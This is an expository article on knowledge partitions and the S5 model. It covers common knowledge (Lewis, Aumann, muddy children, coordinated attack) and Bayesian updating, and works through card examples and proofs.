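# Knowledge partitions and the S5 model: common knowledge, Bayesian updating and mistaken belief revision

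## Possible worlds, partitions and what an agent knows

The partition model is the standard mathematical account of knowledge in game theory and economics. Logicians and computer scientists use an equivalent model called S5. Both start from a list of the ways things could be, divided into groups of possibilities that an agent (a person, or anything else that takes in information) cannot tell apart. The agent knows which group contains the truth, but not which possibility in the group is true. Everything the agent knows follows from this grouping, including what it knows about its own knowledge.

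The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave modern form to the idea that to know something is to have ruled out the alternatives. His book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is the founding text of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Ralph Strode had formulated a general system of rules for reasoning about knowledge as early as 1387, and G. H. von Wright opened the modern formal study in 1951. Hintikka contributed an interpretation of such rules, in which an agent knows that p if p is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, describes knowledge on this view as eliminating uncertainty.

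Several logicians developed possible-worlds semantics independently in the 1950s, and Saul Kripke gave it its present form in 1963. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a valuation that specifies the worlds at which each basic sentence is true, and an accessibility relation for each agent. The accessibility relation is the set of pairs (w, v) such that at world w the agent considers world v possible. "The agent knows that φ" is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from w. The definition puts no restriction on the relation, and adding different restrictions gives notions of knowledge with different properties.

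Economists approached the subject differently. In a short 1976 paper, the game theorist Robert Aumann began with a set of states and a partition of it for each agent, and used no formulas. In *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues show how to translate between the two approaches. Each formula corresponds to the set of worlds at which it is true, and when the accessibility relations come from partitions, both approaches give the same answer about who knows what. The version with sets is shorter, and probabilities attach to it directly.

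### States, events and the operator K

A state describes one way things could be, in every respect relevant to the case at hand. Philosophers call it a possible world. Ω is the set of all states, and ω is a single state. An event is a set of states, and it occurs if the true state belongs to it. For example, the event that it is raining in London is the set of all states in which it is raining in London. Two events both occur exactly when the true state lies in their intersection. The negation of an event E is its complement ¬E, the set of states outside E.

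The possibility correspondence P gives, for each state ω, the set P(ω) of states the agent considers possible when ω is the true state. The agent rules out all other states. P carries the same information as Kripke's accessibility relation, since ω' belongs to P(ω) exactly when ω' is accessible from ω. We have not yet imposed any conditions on P, so P(ω) could even leave out ω itself, in which case the agent would have ruled out the true state.

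The knowledge operator K turns an event into another event:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is the set of states at which every state the agent considers possible lies in E. If any of those possible states lies outside E, the agent cannot rule out that E is false and so does not know E. K(E) is itself an event, so K can be applied to it again, and K(K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it knows E. With a second agent, the operators can also alternate to represent one agent's knowledge of what the other knows.

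### Nine states and two agents

Suppose someone draws a card from a pack of nine, numbered 1 to 9. There are nine states, one for each number. Anne learns only whether the number is between 1 and 4, between 5 and 8, or equal to 9. Bob learns only whether it falls in the lowest, the middle or the highest third. Their partitions are

Anne: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

Bob: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}

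and each of the sets listed is a cell. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses the same pair of partitions to study how two people's opinions converge. For a partition, P(ω) is the cell that contains ω, so P(2) is {1, 2, 3, 4} for Anne and {1, 2, 3} for Bob.

Let E = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} be the event that the number is at most 5. If the card is a 2, every number Anne considers possible is at most 5, so she knows E. If the card is a 5, E is still true, but Anne's cell is {5, 6, 7, 8}, so she cannot exclude a 6 and does not know E. Likewise, Bob does not know E when the card is a 4 or a 5, because his middle cell also contains 6. Checking each state gives the following.

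| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| States at which the agent knows E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| States at which the agent knows that E is false | 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| States at which the agent does not know whether E | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6 |

Anne and Bob also know when they do not know E. Anne does not know E at states 5 to 9. This set is the union of two of her cells, so whenever the true state lies in it, her whole cell does too, and she knows that she does not know E. The same reasoning applies to Bob, who does not know E at states 4 to 9, which is also a union of two of his cells. This holds for any partition and any event E, because K(E) is the union of the cells that fit inside E. Its complement is therefore the union of the remaining cells, and an agent always knows a union of its own cells when it occurs.

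When the card is a 1, Anne and Bob both know E, that the number is at most 5, but Anne does not know that Bob knows it. Anne knows E on {1, 2, 3, 4}, which contains Bob's cell {1, 2, 3}, so Bob knows that Anne knows E. Bob knows E only on {1, 2, 3}, and no cell of Anne's fits inside that set. As far as she can tell, the card may be a 4, in which case Bob could not rule out a 6.

### The axioms of S5, and why they amount to a partition

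Logicians characterise a notion of knowledge by the general principles it obeys, four of which matter here. Their labels are historical, and the axiom called K is different from the operator K.

| Axiom | In words | For events | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (distribution) | An agent who knows E, and knows that E implies F, knows F | K(E) ∩ K(¬E ∪ F) ⊆ K(F) | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) |
| T (truth) | Whatever an agent knows is true | K(E) ⊆ E | Kφ → φ |
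| 4 (positive introspection) | An agent who knows something knows that it knows it | K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)) | Kφ → KKφ |
| 5 (negative introspection) | An agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it | ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |

The system with all four is S5, the fifth of the modal logics that C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford set out in *Symbolic Logic* (1932).

Defining knowledge by possible worlds guarantees axiom K for every possibility correspondence P. If all the states in P(ω) lie in E, and all of them lie either outside E or in F, then all of them lie in F. The other three axioms each impose a condition on P, which can be found by applying the axiom to the event P(ω). This is the strongest event the agent knows at ω, and the agent knows it because P(ω) is a subset of itself.

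T holds exactly when ω ∈ P(ω) for every state ω. Logicians call such a relation reflexive. The agent knows the event P(ω) at ω, so if T holds, that event is true at ω, which means that ω ∈ P(ω). Conversely, if ω ∈ P(ω) and the agent knows E at ω, then P(ω) ⊆ E, so ω ∈ E.

Axiom 4 holds exactly when the relation is transitive, meaning that if ω' ∈ P(ω), then P(ω') ⊆ P(ω). Any state the agent would consider possible at ω' is then one it already considers possible at ω. To derive transitivity from the axiom, we use the fact that the agent knows P(ω) at ω. By axiom 4 it knows that it knows this, so it also knows P(ω) at every ω' in P(ω), which means that P(ω') ⊆ P(ω). Conversely, if the relation is transitive and the agent knows E at ω, then P(ω') ⊆ P(ω) ⊆ E for every ω' in P(ω). The agent therefore knows E at every state it considers possible at ω, so at ω it knows that it knows E.

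Axiom 5 requires the reverse inclusion, P(ω) ⊆ P(ω') whenever ω' ∈ P(ω). A relation with this property is called Euclidean. Every state the agent considers possible at ω is then also possible for it at ω'. To see that the axiom implies the inclusion, suppose the axiom holds but the inclusion fails for some ω' in P(ω). Then the agent at ω does not know the event P(ω'). By axiom 5 it knows that it does not know this event, so it does not know the event at ω' either. But the agent does know P(ω') at ω', which is a contradiction. For the converse, suppose the inclusion always holds and the agent does not know E at ω. Then some state in P(ω) lies outside E. That state also belongs to P(ω') for every ω' in P(ω), so the agent does not know E at any state it considers possible. It therefore knows at ω that it does not know E.

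Axioms T, 4 and 5 together imply that the sets P(ω) partition Ω. By T, every state ω lies in its own set P(ω), so the sets cover Ω. By 4 and 5, P(ω') = P(ω) whenever ω' ∈ P(ω). If two sets P(ω₁) and P(ω₂) share a state ω', then P(ω₁) = P(ω') = P(ω₂). Any two of the sets are therefore either identical or disjoint.

Conversely, if P(ω) is the partition cell containing ω, then ω belongs to P(ω), and P(ω') = P(ω) for any ω' in the same cell. All three conditions therefore hold, and so do all three axioms.

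Axiom 4 is superfluous because it follows from T and 5. If ω' is in P(ω), the condition for 5 gives P(ω) ⊆ P(ω'). By T, ω belongs to P(ω) and hence to P(ω'). Applying the condition for 5 with the two states exchanged then gives P(ω') ⊆ P(ω), which is the condition for 4. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, express the same fact in terms of relations by stating that a reflexive and Euclidean relation is always an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive). Textbooks tend to list 4 anyway, because doing so makes explicit a philosophical commitment that is otherwise easy to overlook.

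Anyone who doubts the partition model must therefore reject T or 5. Philosophers have raised objections to both introspection axioms, and in the 1980s economists began to study agents without negative introspection. Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5, so his view is closer to the weaker system S4 than to S5, which most applications of his idea now use.

### Where the cells come from

The axioms describe a partition from the inside, by what it is like to have one. There is also a more mechanical route, and it probably explains the model's popularity better than any argument about introspection. Suppose the agent observes a signal, and the signal depends on the state: s(ω) is what the agent sees, hears or reads when ω is true. An agent who understands how signals depend on states will consider possible exactly those states that would have produced the signal it received,

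P(ω) = {ω' : s(ω') = s(ω)}

and "produces the same signal as" is automatically reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The signal sorts the states into cells. Every partition arises in this way, since one can always take the name of the cell as the signal.

Fagin and colleagues illustrate the point with three cards, A, B and C. Two players receive one card each and the third stays face down, so there are six states, written (A, B), (A, C) and so on, with player 1's card first. Player 1's signal is the card in hand. At (A, B), player 1 considers (A, B) and (A, C) possible, while player 2 considers (A, B) and (C, B) possible. The example also shows why a model must contain states that an agent has excluded. At (A, B), player 1 knows that the state is not (B, C). But player 1 considers (A, C) possible, and at (A, C) player 2 would hold C and could not exclude (B, C). Deleting (B, C) would therefore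 misdescribe what player 1 knows about player 2.

An agent who "understands how signals depend on states" also learns from the absence of a signal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe cannot see into the yard and wonders whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe's partition has two cells, hen and no hen, and each includes states with and without the dog. When Zoe hears nothing, she has to conclude that the hen is absent to end up in the right cell. Someone who learned from sounds but never from silence would rule out the states without a hen on hearing a cluck, and would rule out nothing otherwise. The sets of states this listener considered possible in the two cases would overlap without being equal, so they would not form a partition.

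### Where the states come from

In the simplest approach, used by Aumann in 1976 and also by Kripke, states are bare labels and the modeller stipulates the partitions along with them. This is harmless for nine numbered cards, but the calculation that Bob knows that Anne knows E relied on Bob knowing how Anne's information depends on the card. It remains open whether he does know this, and whether the model has to assume it.

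Liang points out that the assumption is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about someone's partition can be built into the states. Suppose a number is 1 or 2 and agent 1 learns which. Agent 1 is unsure whether agent 2 has learned it too (case c, complete information) or has learned nothing (case t, trivial information). Expressing this takes four states, which describe who knows what as well as the number: (1, c), (1, t), (2, c) and (2, t). Agent 1's cells are {(1, c), (1, t)} and {(2, c), (2, t)}. Agent 2's cells are {(1, c)}, {(2, c)} and {(1, t), (2, t)}. At (1, c) both agents know that the number is 1, but agent 1 does not know whether agent 2 knows it.

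The same question arises about the larger model's own partitions, however, and one can go on enlarging the model. Dov Samet, in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (1990), and Aumann, in *Interactive Epistemology I* (1999), instead build the states out of sentences. They start with basic sentences about the world and form new ones by adding "not", "Anne knows that", "Bob knows that" and so on, as many times as they like. A state is a complete and coherent list of those sentences that are true together, so it already contains every truth about what Anne knows, what she knows about Bob's knowledge, and so on.

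This construction derives the partitions from the lists instead of stipulating them. Let Anne consider ω' possible at ω if everything she knows in ω is true in ω'. By T, she considers ω itself possible. Now take any ω' that she considers possible. If she knows f in ω, then by axiom 4 she knows in ω that she knows f, so "Anne knows that f" is true in ω'. If she does not know f in ω, then by axiom 5 she knows in ω that she does not know it, so "Anne does not know that f" is true in ω'. Anne therefore knows the same sentences in both states. The states she considers possible at ω are those that agree with ω on every sentence beginning "Anne knows that", and this agreement is an equivalence relation. How Anne's information depends on the state follows from what the sentences mean, so it is not a separate fact that Bob might not know.

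The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any model with a fixed finite number of states fails to represent some pattern of knowledge about knowledge among several agents, so a space built from all the sentences has to be infinite. Applied work almost always uses small stipulated models instead, and the construction from sentences offers reassurance that this involves no circularity. The construction is also close to Hintikka's original conception. According to Wang, Hintikka was never happy with the term "possible worlds", because the items in his own models were only partial descriptions of worlds.

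### Logical omniscience

The model assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience. By axiom K, the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows. It also knows whatever is true at all states, since P(ω) ⊆ Ω. Both properties hold for every P. The assumption is even stronger when knowledge is defined over events. "The card is a 7" and "the card is the fourth prime number" describe the same event, {7}, so nobody in the model could know one without knowing the other.

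Under this idealisation, agents can be ignorant only because they lack information. A logically omniscient agent who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win, and one who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them without needing a proof or calculation. The model therefore excludes agents who run out of time or memory, or who make mistakes in arithmetic.

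Hintikka recognised in 1962 that someone who knows that p "may fail to see that p entails q". His first remedy was to change the terminology. Calling people inconsistent ordinarily suggests that they are dishonest or irrational, but someone who knows the axioms of a theory and denies a remote consequence need not be either. Hintikka proposed to say only that the denial is "indefensible", meaning that it would not survive if someone pointed out the consequence. Critics replied that this treats a limit on the person's abilities as a defect in the proposition. In the 1970s he admitted "impossible possible worlds", in which contradictions may hold. An agent who has not noticed that a description is contradictory may count it among the possibilities, and so fail to know the logical truth that would exclude it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both remedies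 fail. He also argues that a third proposal, by Max Cresswell, once amended, reduces to a list of the sentences the agent knows, a kind of theory that advocates of possible worlds tend to criticise.

A more modest response is to keep the mathematics but interpret K(E) as "E follows from the agent's information", so that omniscience no longer attributes extraordinary reasoning to the agent. Logics of awareness do this by calling K implicit knowledge and defining explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge of something the agent is also aware of. An agent may be unaware of some logical consequences of what it explicitly knows, so its explicit knowledge need not include them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2011) compares awareness and impossible worlds with two other approaches. One simply lists the known sentences, and the other counts as known whatever the agent's algorithm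 can compute. For the partition model, reading K as implicit knowledge seems safest. This reading suits problems in which information is scarce and reasoning is easy, such as a simple card game, but it fits chess badly because the reasoning there is hard.

### Knowledge and belief

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false, so a model of belief must drop axiom T. The usual replacement is the weaker axiom D, which requires only that beliefs be consistent. Under D, the possibility correspondence P(ω) is never empty, so the agent always considers at least one state possible, though the true state may not be among them. Replacing T with D and keeping both introspection axioms gives the system KD45.

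Halpern and Pucella describe the difference between KD45 and S5 for a single agent using a set of worlds W and the subset W' that the agent considers possible. The agent satisfies KD45 if W' is not empty, and S5 if W' is the whole of W. An agent has false beliefs when the true world lies in W but outside W'.

A small change to the card example allows for a false belief. Suppose Anne mishears whenever the card is a 9 and thinks she has learned that it is between 5 and 8. Then P(9) = {5, 6, 7, 8}, and everything else stays the same. At 9 she falsely believes that the card is between 5 and 8. Both introspection axioms still hold, because at each of the states she considers possible she would consider the same four states possible. She also believes that she has this belief, and she could not find the mistake by examining her own beliefs.

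## Common knowledge, from Lewis in 1969 to Aumann in 1976

In the card example, Anne and Bob can both know something without Anne knowing that Bob knows it. This matters when people try to coordinate. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, so each has to work out what the other expects, and what the other thinks they expect. The philosopher David Lewis took up such problems in *Convention* (1969). He asked what people must know about one another for their behaviour to count as a convention rather than a lucky coincidence.

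The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells Lewis's argument with a couple named Liz and Robert. Suppose both go to the second floor, each expecting the other to go there mindlessly. They meet, but each is wrong about the other, because both chose deliberately. Lewis held that a convention cannot rest on such mistakes. The same mistake can occur one level up. Liz may realise that Robert chose deliberately, but believe that he thinks she acted mindlessly. Lewis therefore required common knowledge, which means that each must know the relevant facts, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know them, and so on without end.

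Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, so Lewis spoke of reasons to believe, which people can have without drawing every conclusion. He also gave a finite set of conditions that generates the whole series. Suppose a student says in front of the class that the instructor will be late. Every student then has reason to believe that the remark was made. The remark also gives each student reason to believe that the instructor will be late and that the others have reason to believe the remark was made. Lewis called such a remark a basis for common knowledge. If the students know that they share the same standards of reasoning, each can conclude that the others expect the instructor to be late, then that the others have concluded the same about everyone else, and so on. Because the account concerns belief, Lewis later called his term "unfortunate, since there is no assurance that it will be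 knowledge".

Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report that became a paper in 1969, though Lewis usually gets the credit for the idea. Friedell already worked with sets of states. Aumann defined common knowledge independently in 1976, for a theorem about whether two people can knowingly hold different opinions.

### Three definitions

Let K₁ be Anne's knowledge operator and K₂ Bob's. The event that both know E is

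M(E) = K₁(E) ∩ K₂(E)

and M²(E) = M(M(E)) is the event that both know that both know E. Applying M to E n times gives Mⁿ(E). With more agents, M(E) is the intersection of all their K(E), and everything below carries over.

The most direct definition follows Lewis's series. E is common knowledge at ω if ω belongs to Mⁿ(E) for every n ≥ 1.

Another definition uses public events. An event F is self-evident to an agent if it cannot occur without the agent knowing it, and public if it is self-evident to every agent, so that F ⊆ M(F). E is common knowledge at ω if some public event contains ω and lies inside E. The public event corresponds to Lewis's basis, but Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that the resemblance is superficial. On their reading, Lewis's agents infer the conclusion from the basis by reasoning that they endorse, and set inclusion does not represent any reasoning.

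Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge directly from the partitions. One partition is coarser than another if each of its cells is a union of cells of the other. The meet of Anne's and Bob's partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than both. E is common knowledge at ω if E contains every state in ω's cell of the meet. This definition replaces infinitely many conditions with one that we can check by looking at the partitions.

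### Why the definitions agree

The proof relies on Aumann's notion of a reachable state. A state ω' is reachable from ω if a chain of states leads from ω to ω' in which each state shares a cell of Anne's or Bob's partition with the next. Liang pictures the two partitions as rows, one above the other, and the reachable states as those an ant starting at ω can get to by walking within cells and climbing between rows without changing state. Let R(ω) be the set of states reachable from ω.

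The sets R(ω) are the cells of the meet. Reachability is an equivalence relation, since chains can be reversed and joined end to end, so these sets form a partition. It is coarser than Anne's and Bob's because every state in a cell of either partition can be reached from any other state in that cell. In any partition coarser than both, the cell around ω contains every state one step from ω, hence every state two steps away, and so on, so it contains all of R(ω). The sets R(ω) therefore form the finest partition coarser than both.

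It remains to show that each definition implies the next.

1. Suppose ω belongs to Mⁿ(E) for every n, and let ω' be reachable from ω in n steps. The first step leads to a state that Anne or Bob considers possible at ω. Both know Mⁿ⁻¹(E) at ω, so this state belongs to Mⁿ⁻¹(E). By the same reasoning the next state belongs to Mⁿ⁻²(E), and after n steps we find that ω' belongs to E. Hence R(ω) ⊆ E, which is Aumann's condition.
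2. Suppose R(ω) ⊆ E. R(ω) contains ω and is a union of Anne's cells and also a union of Bob's. An agent always knows a union of its own cells when it occurs, so R(ω) is a public event inside E.
3. Suppose F is a public event that contains ω and lies inside E. Whoever knows F also knows E, so F ⊆ M(F) ⊆ M(E). Both agents therefore know M(E) whenever they know F, which gives F ⊆ M(F) ⊆ M²(E). Repeating the step shows that F ⊆ Mⁿ(E) for every n, and ω belongs to F.

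The argument also shows that R(ω) is the smallest public event containing ω, and that the public events are exactly the unions of cells of the meet. An event that contains no cell of the meet is never common knowledge, no matter how many levels of the series it satisfies.

### Levels of knowledge in the card example

Anne's cells were {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}, and Bob's were {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Suppose the card is a 2, and let F = {1, 2, 3, 4} be the event that it is at most 4. Both know F, since it contains Anne's cell {1, 2, 3, 4} and Bob's cell {1, 2, 3}. Bob also knows that Anne knows F. But Anne cannot exclude a 4, and if the card were a 4, Bob would not know F. So Anne does not know that Bob knows F, and F is not common knowledge.

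A weaker claim holds at higher levels of the series. The table below lists the states at which each level of knowledge holds for F and for the event that the card is not a 9.

| | The card is at most 4 | The card is not a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both know it | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Both know that both know it | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Three levels | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| Four levels | none | none |

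When the card is a 2, Anne and Bob both know that it is not a 9, and both know that they both know this. A third level of "both know that" also holds, but the fourth fails because a 9 is four steps away. Anne considers a 4 possible, at 4 Bob would consider a 6 possible, at 6 Anne would consider a 7 possible, and at 7 Bob would consider a 9 possible. This chain passes through every cell of both partitions, so all nine states are reachable from 2 and the meet has a single cell, Ω. The only thing Anne and Bob ever have common knowledge of is that the card has a number from 1 to 9.

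In other cases the meet is finer. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, uses a number from 1 to 6, about which the agents have these partitions:

Anne: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6}

Bob: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6}

The cells overlap in a chain from 1 to 5, but no cell contains both 6 and another number. The meet therefore consists of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}. If the number is 6, this is common knowledge, and so is everything that follows from it, such as that the number is not 1. If the number is 4, both know that it is not 1, and both know that both know it. But the third level fails, because three steps lead from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1.

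### What a public announcement changes

Suppose the dealer has promised to say aloud whether the card is at most 4, and the card is again a 2. The announcement splits any cell that contains both numbers up to 4 and numbers above 4. Anne has no such cell, but Bob's middle cell splits into {4} and {5, 6}, so his partition becomes {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}. The meet now has two cells, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, and F has become common knowledge.

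Neither Anne nor Bob has learned anything about the card. Her cell is still {1, 2, 3, 4} and his is still {1, 2, 3}. The announcement changes only what Bob would have known if the card had been a 4, a 5 or a 6. The 4 is the only one of these numbers that Anne considers possible, and Bob's ignorance of F at 4 was all that had kept her from knowing that he knew F.

The best-known puzzle about common knowledge depends on the same effect. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, take their version from the logician Jon Barwise. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If the children reason perfectly and answer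 simultaneously, they all say no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy ones say yes the k-th time. If k is greater than 1, every child could already see some mud, so the father's remark told them nothing new about anyone's forehead, but without it they would keep saying no forever.

With three children there are eight states, one for each way the mud could be distributed. Each child's cells are pairs of states that differ only in that child's own forehead. Without the father's announcement, every child would answer no in every state, so the answers rule nothing out, however often he asks. Changing one forehead at a time can lead from any state to any other, so the meet has a single cell containing all eight states. Even if all three children are muddy, the first considers it possible that only the other two are. In that case the second would consider it possible that only the third is, and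 then the third would consider it possible that nobody is. So when all three are muddy, everyone knows that everyone knows that at least one is muddy, but the third level of "everyone knows" fails.

The father's remark publicly excludes the state with no mud. A child who was the only muddy one would now say yes to the first question, so when all three say no, they publicly exclude the three states with one muddy child. By the same reasoning, the second round of answers excludes the three states with two, leaving only the state with three. The children do not need common knowledge for this. Halpern and Moses point out that k levels are enough, but k − 1 are not. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the others noticing, they would have been no better off than before.

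### Are the partitions themselves common knowledge?

Aumann noticed that his definition seems to assume that the partitions are common knowledge. He replied that the assumption "constitutes no loss of generality", because uncertainty about someone's information can be built into the states, as in the earlier four-state model. He constructed states from sentences in an attempt to build in all such uncertainty.

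Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model*, found a gap in that construction. He agrees with Aumann that every player must understand what "Anne knows that" means. But players can understand the phrase without knowing her partition, because the sentences true at each state do not determine it.

Heifetz's example has two players and one basic sentence. Anne's type is an infinite string of zeros and ones. Her first digit is 1 if she knows whether the basic sentence is true, her second is 1 if she knows Bob's first digit, her third is 1 if she knows Bob's second digit, and so on. Bob's string works in the same way. The truth of a sentence in which "Anne knows that" and "Bob knows that" are nested n deep depends only on the first n digits of each string and on whether the basic sentence is true. Suppose Anne also learns whether the digits of Bob's that she cannot see eventually become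 constant. No finite number of digits determines this, so her new information splits her cell in two without changing the truth of any sentence in the language. Heifetz shows that there are as many pairs of partitions that fit the same sentences as there are sets of real numbers. The partitions Aumann chose are the coarsest that fit, and Heifetz concludes that treating them as common knowledge is an informal but meaningful assumption.

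The gap concerns only facts about infinitely many levels at once. Heifetz notes that it does not arise when beliefs are ordinary probabilities, since these already determine what a player believes about such facts. Infinitely long sentences can also close the gap for a particular model, although no fixed length is enough for all models. The gap cannot arise in a model with nine cards, but there the modeller has already stipulated the partitions.

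Moscati defends Aumann's conclusion with a different argument, which works for any set of states. Suppose the number in his example is 1. Anne's cell is {1, 2}, so she knows that the number is at most 3. Bob knows that the number is at most 4 exactly when it is 1, 2 or 3. "The number is at most 3" and "Bob knows that the number is at most 4" are therefore the same event, {1, 2, 3}, and K applies to events however they are described. Since Anne knows the first, she also knows the second, with no further assumption about what she knows of Bob's partition. The same argument can be repeated at every level.

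A real Anne might not realise that the two descriptions coincide. Moscati accepts this objection and traces the difficulty to the operator K, which does not distinguish between descriptions of the same event. Under K, the agent also immediately knows every event that contains her cell. The same idealisation made it impossible to know that the card is a 7 without knowing that it is the fourth prime number. Moscati also rejects Aumann's later argument that "knowing" Bob's operator only means knowing what it is for Bob to know something. If Anne knows that Bob knows it will snow, she can rule out anything he would do only if he didn't know, but she can't rule this out just by understanding what it would mean for him to know it.

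Moscati seems right about the formalism, where the question whether Anne knows Bob's partition cannot arise. But the model may not fit the real Anne. If she has no idea how Bob gets his information, a model that gives Bob a single partition over the card numbers describes her wrongly, and the modeller has to add states until it describes her correctly.

### Can common knowledge arise at all?

The partitions so far have been fixed. When knowledge changes over time, a state has to specify the time as well as the course of events, and the agents' cells contain pairs of a history and a time. Halpern and Moses inferred that when E becomes common knowledge, everyone must come to know this at the same instant, because E is common knowledge only if everyone knows that it is.

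Small uncertainties about timing are enough to prevent this. Gonczarowski and Moses give a simple proof with two histories in *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023). Suppose Alice sends Bob an undated message that always takes either one or two seconds to arrive. She sends it at noon in both histories. In the first, both clocks are right and the message takes one second. In the second, it takes two seconds and Bob's clock is one second behind. Everything looks the same to Alice in both histories, and in both, Bob's clock shows one second past noon when the message arrives.

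Alice cannot tell ten seconds past noon in the first history from ten seconds past noon in the second, and Bob cannot tell that moment in the second history from nine seconds past noon in the first. These two steps lead back one second, and repeating them leads to a moment before noon, when Alice had not yet sent anything. Because that moment is reachable from every later one, it never becomes common knowledge that she sent the message.

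In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider a message from Alice to Bob that arrives within some time ε. After ε, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. After 2ε, she knows that Bob knows that she knows that Bob knows, and each further round takes another ε. They never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. But if they share a clock and the message states that Alice sent it at time m, then at m + ε both know that it must have arrived and that the clock shows m + ε, so it is common knowledge that she sent it.

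Messages that may get lost cause a more serious problem. Two generals, A and B, are on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If A's messenger gets through, A does not know it. B can send him back with a confirmation, but then B does not know whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals follow a correct plan and attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not be common knowledge without them. Since the generals would not attack without any messages, they never attack. No finite number of levels of knowing what the other knows is enough here, unlike in the muddy children puzzle.

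Taken literally, the result about timing means that a handshake does not make an agreement common knowledge, since the two parties never perceive it at exactly the same moment. Fagin and colleagues reply that this depends on how finely one models time. If the children need between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what their father says, they never have common knowledge of it in a model that measures time in milliseconds. They still give the right answers in the right rounds, so a model that measures time only in rounds is good enough unless the puzzle requires them to speak at precisely the same instant. For other purposes, Fagin and colleagues suggest weaker kinds of common knowledge that correspond to acting at nearly the same time, or eventually.

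Gonczarowski and Moses instead change the definition. They attach each person's knowledge to an event that person can observe, and drop the requirement that these events be simultaneous. The content of the message is common knowledge between Alice at sending and Bob at receipt if Alice knows at sending that Bob will know at receipt that Alice knew the content at sending, and so on without end. This definition is equivalent to the old one if knowledge does not change over time, and weaker if it does. The content of a note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge in this sense even if the flight takes between seven and eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive, because then no history contains the sending without the receipt or the receipt without the sending.

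One of their examples uses the generals again, but this time the messenger always gets through. The first general learns around noon that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. The messenger takes between one and two hours, each army needs an hour to prepare, and neither general has an accurate clock. Under the old definition, the generals have no common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Yet it is clearly sensible for the first general to start preparing when he sends the messenger and for the second to start when the messenger arrives, and the new definition applies to these moments.

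The theorem of Halpern and Moses still holds for common knowledge as Aumann defined it, but the new definition shows that much of what people do by relying on common knowledge never required simultaneity. In the example, the generals can prepare at different times, and the attack needs no further message because both can see the sun go down. The new definition does not help generals whose messengers may be captured. Gonczarowski and Moses count this in its favour, because coordination does fail in such cases.

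## Bayesian updating on a partition

A partition determines what an agent knows, but not how likely the agent thinks the remaining possibilities are. If Anne learns only that the card is between 1 and 4, we cannot work out from her partition what odds she would accept on a 3. For that we need a prior, which assigns each state ω a probability p(ω), with the probabilities adding up to 1. The prior represents what the agent believes before learning anything. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

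### From prior to posterior

Let Π(ω) be the cell that contains ω. This is the same set as P(ω), and the new symbol avoids confusion with the probability p. At ω, the agent's posterior probability for an event A is

p(A | Π(ω)) = p(A ∩ Π(ω)) / p(Π(ω))

The agent sets the probability of every state outside the cell to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If one state in the cell was twice as likely as another before, it still is. This rule is called conditionalisation, and an agent who follows it is a Bayesian. Liang assumes that every cell has positive prior probability, since otherwise rescaling would require dividing by zero.

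Suppose all nine cards are equally likely, and let A = {3, 4} be the event that the card is a 3 or a 4. The prior probability of A is 2/9. The posteriors are as follows.

| Agent | Cell | Probability of the cell | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Anne | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 4/9 | 0 |
| Anne | {9} | 1/9 | 0 |
| Bob | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
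| Bob | {7, 8, 9} | 1/3 | 0 |

If we weight each of Anne's posteriors by the probability of its cell, the average is 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/9, which equals the prior. Bob's average is also equal to the prior, since 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

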